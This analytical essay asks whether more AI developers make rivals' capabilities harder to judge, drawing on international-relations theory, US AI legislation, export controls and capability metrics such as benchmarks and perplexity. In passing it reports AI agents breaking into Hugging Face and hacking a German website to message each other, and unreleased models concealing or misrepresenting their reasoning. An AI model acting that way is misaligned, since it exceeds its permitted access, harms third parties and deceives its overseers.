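Allies can make conflict between rivals more likely even when the alliances aren't secret. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) used data on disputes from 1920 to 2001 and on changes in the domestic coalitions that keep leaders in power. Conflict between two rivals became more likely after such a change in a country allied with only one of them, and the effect was strongest when that country was not a democracy. The proposed reason is that the rivals form different views of whether the ally will still help.

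This seems to contradict what Bas and Schub found about uncertain outcomes, since in both cases the doubt concerns third parties. The difference may be whether leaders recognise their uncertainty. A leader who realises that five other powers could join either side has a reason to wait, while one who wrongly concludes that they will stay out does not. Extra powers create more chances for both caution and misjudgment, and these studies don't show which would be more common.

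Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty makes war less likely when the available information justifies it, but can make war more likely when leaders and their advisers treat their information as more precise than it is, as they often do. He expects this mistake to be most common when the officials in charge of diplomacy have no part in the assessment and when leaders have no combat experience. If the same applies to companies, a developer with one rival may become confident that it understands that rival thoroughly, and act on that confidence, without understanding it any better than a developer with ten rivals understands each of them.

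### Ukraine before the 2022 invasion

Ukraine did not assume the worst and escalate in 2021, although scholars have usually expected this of a government that can't read a threatening neighbour's intentions. Russia held large military exercises near the border in April and September, and left some forces in place each time. Ukraine held its own exercise with 8,500 troops in November but did not mobilise, and its leaders publicly played down American warnings. American officials had named Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, as a likely target. When Russian forces arrived there, about 200 national guard soldiers were defending it.

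Part of the explanation is that Ukraine's leaders were unsure what kind of attack to prepare for. In late 2021 they most feared a coup or an assassination, and later they expected a concentrated assault in the eastern Donbas region. Mobilising against a full invasion could have made a coup easier by damaging the economy and confidence in the government. President Zelensky said afterwards that publicising the danger would have cost the country $7 billion a month. Russia could also have postponed its attack and left Ukraine to bear the cost of mobilisation indefinitely.

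Ukraine's leaders were also unsure who would help. The country had no security guarantees, and Zelensky recalled asking foreign governments that warned of an invasion whether they would provide aircraft and air defences, and being told that Ukraine was not in NATO. Germany's defence minister did not want the dispute to affect Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia. A country that is much weaker than its neighbour and can't count on support has good reason to avoid giving that neighbour a pretext to attack.

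Doubt about third parties can therefore make a state cautious in situations where doubt about an enemy's intentions is supposed to make it escalate. Similarly, a developer that would like to propose a pause might keep quiet because it doesn't know whether any other company would back it.

The case is only limited evidence for prudence. Some Ukrainian officials didn't believe that a full invasion was coming, and at least one senior intelligence official held this view until hours before it began. They were mistaken about Russia's intentions, which is different from being careful because one is unsure. Caution also left many Ukrainian units out of position on the first morning, and it didn't keep the peace, since the decision to attack was Russia's.

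The United States also badly underestimated what Ukraine's forces could do, even though it was supplying Ukraine with arms and had no need to spy on it from a distance. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

### Measuring what powers know

Almost all of this research infers what leaders knew from how power was distributed or from what leaders later did. *Research*, Kaplow's list of publications, describes a more direct approach. In *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations* (2021), Kaplow and Erik Gartzke tried to explain why some assessments of military power are more reliable than others, whether or not a war follows. They derived new measures of uncertainty from publicly available estimates of countries' military capabilities. In their theory, uncertainty depends on the state that others are assessing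 and on the overall strategic environment.

The number of rivals would be part of that environment, while a government's secrecy would be a feature of the state itself. The two need to be separated because the Soviet Union was both one of only two superpowers and a closed country. A similar study of AI would collect outside estimates of what each developer could do on a given date, compare them with later evidence of what the developer had at the time, and check whether the errors grew as more companies reached the frontier.

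## How AI companies differ from states

Waltz modelled states on firms in a market, so applying his theory to companies may look like returning it to its origin. *State of nature versus states as firms*, a study of Waltz's reasoning, contrasts this analogy with the one realists usually trace to Thomas Hobbes, in which states resemble people living without a government. It argues that the comparison with firms gives a fuller account of how competition changes the competitors.

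But the firms Waltz compared states to were textbook firms, each with one aim and no internal disagreements. He also pointed out in his 1979 book that real businesses compete within limits set by governments, such as antitrust law and laws against shooting a competitor, while states have hardly any such limits. His claims about uncertainty concern actors without those limits. Whether they hold for AI companies depends on who governs the companies, how they survive, how long they last, how broad their power is, and whether each one acts as a unit.

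### Governments can make companies talk

Governments have the authority to compel AI companies, whereas nobody has the authority to make a great power show its weapons. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used this authority to put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

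Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of these and future models and to tell it about any malicious activity. Around the same time, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The US government could get these companies to hold back models and, in Anthropic's case, to cooperate on future ones, but it is hard to imagine any authority doing the same with the Soviet Union and its missiles.

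*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the order's legal basis and that a legal technology firm sued over it. The roundup also describes a milder measure from the same month, an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The executive order told several agencies to develop a classified way of testing the models, so the results may help the US government compare OpenAI with Google, but Google will learn nothing about OpenAI from them.

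If ten companies each want to keep track of the other nine, they have to make 90 assessments in total. A government that can question all ten has to make only ten assessments, and they should be better. How much the companies then know about each other depends on what the government passes on.

Some rules do require companies to publish information. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for the most advanced models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that companies should publish safety frameworks, which are plans for handling severe risks. Anyone can read a published framework, including a competitor in another country. It describes what the company says it will do about a danger but gives only hints of how capable the company's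 unreleased models are.

### The bills before Congress

Three major bills would let the federal government learn much more about AI companies. None was law on 4 December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

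| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| **Who examines models** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| **Condition for release** | Model meets government safety standards | Government approves the model | No binding federal safety standards |

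The SAFE AI Act would reveal the most about developers' capabilities, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Public benchmarks miss models that companies have not released. The act would also let CAISI require companies to specify limits on how fast their capabilities will grow and to stay within them, which would give the government each company's plans in writing. The sponsors' outline also includes incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

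The act's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once, but most of the act would take 18 months to take effect, more than twice Epoch AI's average estimate of China's lag. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators would arrive around September 2028.

The legislation may also not become law. Democrats take over both houses in January, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, and Democrats will have about 60 per cent of the House and 56 per cent of the Senate.

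How a law defines what companies must report matters as much as whether it passes. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) covers a narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give companies 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so on a strict reading, the bill wouldn't require a company to report a similar accident.

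Companies sometimes keep such things quiet. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, describes press reports about a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. According to those reports, OpenAI officials knew about the incident for weeks before the public did.

The main federal arrangement for now is the White House accord of September 2026, which Duball calls a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. At a meeting in early December, the signatories agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Competitors will learn little from this unless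 the auditors publish something.

### Survival without force

In Waltz's theory, states protect themselves by force as a last resort. An AI company that falls behind may lose its customers and investors, but its competitors can't invade it. It can also ask a government for help against them. Engadget cites earlier reports that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models after Amazon and other companies warned that people could bypass the models' safeguards.

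Companies can report what they learn about each other to the government, whereas the two superpowers had no higher authority to report to. This gives companies a reason to look for each other's weaknesses, which helps the government learn about them, but it also gives companies a reason to exaggerate. When a company such as Amazon, which develops AI models itself, complains about another developer, an official has to decide how much of the complaint to believe.

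Legal protection might not last until the end of the race. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and the summary of their planned bill mentions systems that could dominate humans, even by overthrowing the US government, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that thought a rival was about to have such a system couldn't rely on a court or the Commerce Department to restrain that rival. It would be close to the position of Waltz's states at the point when misjudging the rival would do the most harm.

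### Rivals that come and go

Great powers usually last long enough for others to get to know them. Waltz noted in 1979 that states disappear much less often than firms. He wrote that he would bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, over companies like Ford and IBM to still exist in a century.

An AI developer can change fundamentally without ceasing to exist. xAI signed the September accord, but the White House's account of the December meeting lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in its place. Anyone who had studied xAI as a start-up funded by investors now has to study it as part of a rocket company with its own revenue. A promise xAI made before the change may still stand, but the people who could break it have different resources and different things to lose.

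Suppose each rival has a 10 per cent chance per year of failing, merging or giving way to a newcomer. After three years, a developer with one rival has a 73 per cent chance of still facing the same one (0.9³). A developer with nine rivals will typically still face six or seven of them, but the chance that all nine remain is only about 6 per cent (0.9²⁷). Turnover therefore limits how well a developer can know a typical rival, and a developer with more rivals is more likely to face at least one that is unfamiliar.

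Mearsheimer's idea that rivals learn each other's limits over time applies less well to AI companies, because many may fail too soon. If 10 per cent of companies failed each year, only 15 per cent would last the 18 years or so that the superpowers may have needed (0.9¹⁸), and it would hardly matter whether there were two companies or ten. A company's failure does give its competitors some information, since they usually hire its staff.

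### Suppliers who serve several rivals

Waltz ranked states on all their capabilities together, including population, territory, resources, wealth, military strength and political stability. AI companies are strong in a narrow field and buy much of the rest of what they need. They often buy from the same sellers, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union never bought their missiles from a common supplier. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, supplies many AI companies. A supplier can also be a competitor. Amazon rents out computing power and offers AI models through its Bedrock service while developing its own Nova models, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes.

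A chip maker knows how many chips each customer has ordered and when they will arrive. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer is using, and perhaps that a very large training run has started. Neither necessarily knows how good the resulting model is, so a supplier might not notice if a developer found a way to train a much better model on the same number of chips.

One supplier can watch ten developers almost as easily as two, so shared suppliers partly offset the difficulty of tracking many rivals. But developers benefit only if the supplier shares what it learns, and a supplier that disclosed its customers' plans would soon lose customers. Amazon also develops AI, so it is tempted to keep what it learns and use it. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed letting companies own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. This would remove the temptation, but the proposal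 is only a framework so far.

A foreign government can also gain access through a supplier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report about a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. US intelligence officials had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang told Congress he hadn't known that she might be an asset or that chips were going to China through the company. He had earlier said he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, a claim Senator Elizabeth Warren disputes.

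Even an honest supplier with careful records may not know where its chips end up. Export controls also give Chinese developers a reason to buy chips elsewhere, and if they do, fewer suppliers will have information about both sides of the race.

### Who decides

Waltz treated each state as a single actor that wants, at a minimum, to survive. He knew that real states have factions, but he thought competitive pressure mattered more. This simplification is harder to apply to AI companies because control of them can change within days. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board directly. After that, a Chinese official might reasonably wonder whom Nvidia's chief executive answers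 to.

Staff can also disagree with management. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, and that one of them said the firing was for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. An Anthropic researcher resigned and warned in public that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Outsiders learn from such disputes. Rivals would learn less from a disciplined company with no dissenters. A race with many companies has more people who might come into conflict with their employers.

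Yet quarrels also make a company's intentions harder to predict, because the people involved may not know who will win. Anthropic's position on regulation in late 2026 is an example. In October, a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as introduced and took it as a sign that business interests were winning out over safety.

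Six weeks later Amodei published an outline for legislation that included evaluators embedded in companies and government power to block unsafe models. It also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The company may have changed its mind under criticism, different people may have written the two documents, or the company may have asked for less in private than in public. A rival trying to predict what Anthropic will support next year would draw a different conclusion from each explanation, and would face this uncertainty regardless of the number of rivals.

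### The technopolar argument

Some people think comparisons like these underrate the companies. In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that a handful of large technology companies rival states for geopolitical influence, and that most analysis of competition between the United States and China was "stuck in a statist paradigm". In his view, these companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space and, according to a 2025 sequel excerpted by The Living Library, increasingly over the physical world. If he is right, an analyst who counts only the United States and China in the AI race leaves out most of the actors.

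Recent events partly support him. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government about them, after which the National Security Agency called for immediate work on better standards. Governments have long kept their most advanced codebreaking secret from companies, but in this case the government depended on companies to learn of the weaknesses.

The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* answered "Not really". In June 2026, one order from one department was enough to take Anthropic's most advanced models away from its customers, which is strong evidence for that answer. Bremmer himself accepted that the companies' power to act is limited. According to GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he sketched three possible futures in 2021, including one in which states reassert control during a technological cold war. The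 United States looks closer to that future now than it did then, although the companies helped write the terms.

Waltz's argument about information depends on actors being able to refuse to answer questions, as great powers can. An AI company might have more influence than most countries and still have to answer a subpoena. Bremmer's argument is stronger where officials lack the skill to know what to ask, because they then learn about a company's capability only when the company chooses to tell them.

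### Companies inside national blocs

An order from the US Commerce Department binds Anthropic but not DeepSeek. The US government can therefore find out about unreleased American models in ways that it can't about Chinese ones, and the Chinese government presumably has the opposite advantage. The US government can question a new American developer but has to guess about a new Chinese one, so the number of developers in the other bloc matters more to a government than the total. Companies are worse off than governments because they can't compel anyone to give them information.

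Foreign governments also have to work out whether a company is acting for itself or for its state. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, someone in Beijing who knew only about the delay could have attributed it to technical trouble, caution or a government order. Technical trouble would suggest that OpenAI was weaker than it looked, caution would be evidence of the company's intentions, and an order would be evidence of Washington's. The press reported the reason for this delay, but an American who notices that a Chinese company has delayed a model may have to guess.

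Public statements raise the same difficulty. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which sounds like something an American official might say. But when he called for a slower pace in September, Trump dismissed the idea and called the claim that AI would take over the world a hoax. A Chinese analyst who assumed that Amodei's call reflected American policy would have been wrong about Washington, but ignoring it because Washington disagreed would have left the analyst surprised when Anthropic put off training its next model.

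Judging whether AI companies are acting for their governments gets harder as the number of companies grows, since each has its own relationship with its government. Some may take instructions, others may only share a few opinions with their government, and one company may switch between the two within a year. With Waltz's two superpowers, the Soviet Union could assume that the Pentagon was acting on behalf of the United States.

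### One national project or several

A country could end much of this confusion by merging its developers into a single project. Some people have suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) analysed this idea for artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. It considered whether a merger would be good overall, which is a wider question than how it would affect a rival's knowledge. Forethought concluded that the answer was very unclear, and tentatively guessed that a merger would be bad because it would concentrate power.

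A merger would make some things clearer to China. It would have one American project to identify, with one authority speaking for it. A Chinese negotiator who got a promise from Washington would no longer have to ask whether Meta or xAI had agreed to it too. China also wouldn't have to work out which of several companies was ahead.

Less obviously, having several American companies in the race could make it easier for China to estimate the best American model. Someone guessing the result of one die will be right one time in six. Someone guessing the highest of five dice can say "six" and be right about 60 per cent of the time (1 − (5/6)⁵). Similarly, a single project might do well or badly, but if five companies make separate attempts at a better model, one of them will probably do well, and a rival can plan for that. Having more developers makes a strong best model more likely, which is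 alarming, but it can also make the best model more predictable.

The comparison with dice makes the separate companies look better than they are, because it treats their results as independent when they use similar methods and may all succeed or fail together. It also assumes that the rival knows the possible results, which are easier to know for dice than for AI companies.

Secrecy is probably the larger effect. Companies release models because they need customers, and every estimate of the gap between America and China in late 2026 depends on those releases. A state project could do without customers and would probably guard its work better. Forethought expected a merger to make it harder for China to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but thought it might also lead China to try harder.

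The secrecy of the original Manhattan Project worked better against some rivals than others. Soviet intelligence learned a great deal about the bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on it, while German physicists in British custody could hardly believe the news about Hiroshima. A rival may know almost nothing about a secret project unless it has a well-placed spy, in which case it may know more about that project than about five open companies.

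A merger would also affect what China believed about American intentions. Forethought pointed out that if the US government merged its companies to beat China, it might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead. China would then have less doubt about what the United States meant to do, but it would not be reassured. Forethought suggested that China might respond by trying to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

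A rival might learn more from an arrangement between the two extremes, in which several companies keep selling to the public and their government can inspect all of them. The rival could still study the public releases, and the government would have some basis for vouching for its companies. The SAFE AI Act would move the United States in this direction, though China would still have to decide whether to believe what the US government said about its companies.

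## How rivals estimate each other's AI capabilities

A Chinese official who doubts what Washington says about American AI can still test the American models that are on sale. Competing companies also test each other's models. Anthropic, for example, scores OpenAI's models on an internal index. But these tests cover only the models a rival has chosen to release, some time after it built them. To estimate what unreleased models can do, analysts have to rely on evidence from chips, job moves, legal documents and gossip.

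Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is hard to count and that assessments of it are imprecise and frequently wrong. Missile analysts in the Cold War agreed on what to count, but two governments could examine the same AI models and disagree about which government is ahead.

### Test scores and open weights

Most public comparisons start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into one scale. *Epoch AI*, by hugobowne, reports that the index uses item response theory, a method also used to mark exams. The index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare two models that were never given the same test, provided that other models' results link the tests.

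The margin of error in these scores matters when rivals are close. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. A competitor that scored two points lower could still be ahead.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so Understanding AI puts the practical ceiling at around 93 per cent. Near the ceiling, a large difference in ability barely changes the score. In a simplified version of item response theory, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is its ability minus the question's difficulty. Raising *d* from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 50 to 73 per cent, but raising it from 4 to 5 lifts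 the score only from 98.2 to 99.3, a gain that a few faulty questions would be enough to hide.

Harder tests reveal differences again for a while, but test builders are struggling to keep up. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the independent evaluator METR, reported that the capabilities of public models most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Evaluators can also stop publishing their results. In June, the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #172* that the US government had told CAISI to do so.

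Open weights are better evidence of a rival's capabilities than a model available only through an API. Anyone who downloads them can test the model in private, remove its safeguards and train it further to see what it can do. Because Chinese developers mostly publish their weights and the leading American ones mostly don't, Anthropic can examine Moonshot's best public model far more closely than Moonshot can examine Claude. But the weights show only the minimum Moonshot can do, since it may have a better model in-house, and users may need months to find out how to get the most from the published one.

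### Chips, people and paperwork

Computing power has turned out to be a poor guide to the capabilities of individual models, even though large data centres are hard to hide. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports his view that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, and that much recent progress came from better algorithms. An analyst who inferred Claude's abilities from Anthropic's chips would therefore have started with the wrong amount of computing, which doesn't determine those abilities very well anyway.

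McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he concedes that Anthropic cannot see their figures, so one of the best-informed companies in the industry is partly guessing about its closest rivals. Qian finds that Americans who worry about China often mistake its resources for useful capabilities and its ambitions for achievements.

Papers and blog posts reveal methods, usually once the company no longer minds sharing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the cycling term "drafting" for everything a follower gains by staying close behind a leader. This includes training on the leader's outputs, reading about promising techniques and picking up ideas that spread from parties in San Francisco. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. Followers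 evidently learn a good deal this way, but they can know how a rival built its last model without knowing how good its next one is.

Staff who change employers know about models unknown to outsiders, but their knowledge soon goes out of date. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and learned of three unreleased models. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. A researcher who left at the end of June could not have described the finished version of any of them.

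Employees can also be wrong about what they see every day. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two figures measure different things, and research can stall at steps that no single employee controls. Still, a competitor that relied on casual remarks by Anthropic's staff would probably have overestimated how fast the company was progressing.

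Companies are more careful in securities filings, because they can be sued for misleading investors. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic stated that it had "recently" delayed pretraining a new base model by "more than a month". Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts, because of the legal risk, that Anthropic did reschedule something, but objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. A rival could learn from the filing that a large training run would come late, but not when it would start or what Anthropic expected from it. Such filings also cover only companies that sell shares to the public, and the lawyers who draft them aim to disclose risks to investors, not to describe the model.

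Espionage could in principle remove the uncertainty about a particular model. A thief with the weights could test them as if the developer had published them. A thief with only a document or an informant has to worry about whether the source is honest and the information is current. Even stolen weights wouldn't reveal what the victim was about to train. Stealing the weights also erases the victim's lead, because the thief now has the same model, and a victim that doesn't notice the theft will still believe it is ahead.

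### Models that outsiders cannot test

The biggest error in all these estimates probably comes from models that companies have built but not released. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had such models, and that they were far more capable than the public ones. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. One example, repeated in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic presented with the help of an unreleased Claude model. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

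Some of the people who spoke to Axios wanted companies to stop training new models, so they had a reason to emphasise how powerful the hidden ones were. The proofs are harder to dismiss, because a published proof shows the minimum capability of the system behind it, much as published weights do, even if nobody outside can use the system. METR, which saw internal test scores, broadly confirms the account for Anthropic. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the three internal models as better than any the public has seen.

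Leaving out Anthropic's internal models distorts estimates of its speed as well as its position. As thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. The results from internal models rule that out. When METR included them, it found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

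The faster a company improves, the more progress it hides by delaying a release. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. Suppose a company with a growth rate like Anthropic's always waited four months. Its rivals would not see 7.6 months of progress, measured at the old rate (4 × 1.9), which is slightly more than Epoch AI's average estimate of the whole Chinese lag. This is only an illustration, and a company might delay some models longer than others.

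Longer waits would also distort the public comparison between countries. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies held back each model for an extra six months. Chinese companies would have older American models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen. But anyone who compared the models on sale would see a gap of six or seven months shrink to almost nothing. Officials in Washington might then wrongly conclude that China had caught up, unless they knew about the models American companies were holding back.

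Even full access would not reveal everything. Developers often learn what a model can do only after building it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observes, and Axios's sources described advanced models that conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it. In such cases, a developer could misjudge its own model, and a rival's estimate could be wrong as a result.

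### When to show a strength and when to hide it

The gap between public and private models depends partly on what companies gain from closing it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied a similar choice, whether to reveal secret military capabilities during the Cold War. A state that reveals a secret weapon can use it to deter or intimidate an enemy in peacetime, but the enemy can then start working on a defence, which may make the weapon less useful in a war. Green and Long argue that revealing a weapon makes more sense when the enemy can't respond effectively, or when the state has other ways to do the same job and can manage without this one, and that a state should conceal a weapon that is unique and easy to counter.

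AI companies face the same trade-off, but they also have to convince customers, investors and job candidates that they are strong, which weapon designers normally don't. How a competitor can respond depends on what the company reveals. A test score or a proof shows that something is possible, while a description of the method shows how to do it.

Anthropic let METR report that the company was improving about twice as fast and that, by METR's best guess, AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the second figure. McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. A competitor could still learn from the summary that using AI this heavily in research seems to work.

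A single disclosure can also have opposite effects on different rivals. Under Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, evidence of a large American lead would make it easier for Washington to accept a slower pace, but Beijing might respond to the same evidence by spending more. A company with nine rivals has to publish the same thing to all of them, even if it wants to discourage some and reassure others, whereas a company with one rival can choose what to reveal with that rival in mind.

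More rivals can make secrecy less worthwhile, though. If nine other companies are working on similar problems, one of them may find the same technique within months, and the company that kept it secret will have gained little. In Green and Long's terms, such a capability is not very unique.

Observers can learn about a company's capabilities from its decision not to publish its scores. Suppose companies could prove their scores without any drawback, and observers assumed that every silent company was as good as the average silent one. The best of the silent companies would be better than that, so it would publish. The average for the rest would then fall and the next best would publish, until only the weakest stayed silent. In practice, publishing has drawbacks, and a silent company may be hiding a strength. But if eight of ten companies publish, observers will at least ask why the other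 two haven't.

### OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay with pretraining metrics for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets at most companies. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but he thought it more urgent to have a common measure, partly so that companies could agree on limits.

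The measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each point in a text that the model hasn't seen, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To score it, one takes the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, reverses the sign, and averages over the whole text:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(correct token)

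Here *N* is the number of tokens. A lower value of this measure, also called pretraining loss, is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37 and 40 per cent for the correct token. A model at about 0.76, or 47 per cent, was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

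The attraction for anyone comparing companies is that perplexity doesn't wear out the way MMLU did, at least not yet, and that a developer can measure it before deciding what to release. But it misses whatever a model learns afterwards. Modern developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. His examples included OpenAI's own models, which he scored on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

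| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but their index scores span 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so ranking these companies' models by loss alone would have given the wrong order. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

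According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A rival with a low loss is at least fairly strong, but one with a mediocre loss might also be strong. Released models and published proofs have the same defect.

The two curves also can't yet be used to tell which company is ahead. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes are comparable, and the shape of OpenAI's curve is itself open to question. It barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell steeply. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions concerns that this pattern might be an artefact of measurement, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and used only a small sample, but he doubts that this explains it.

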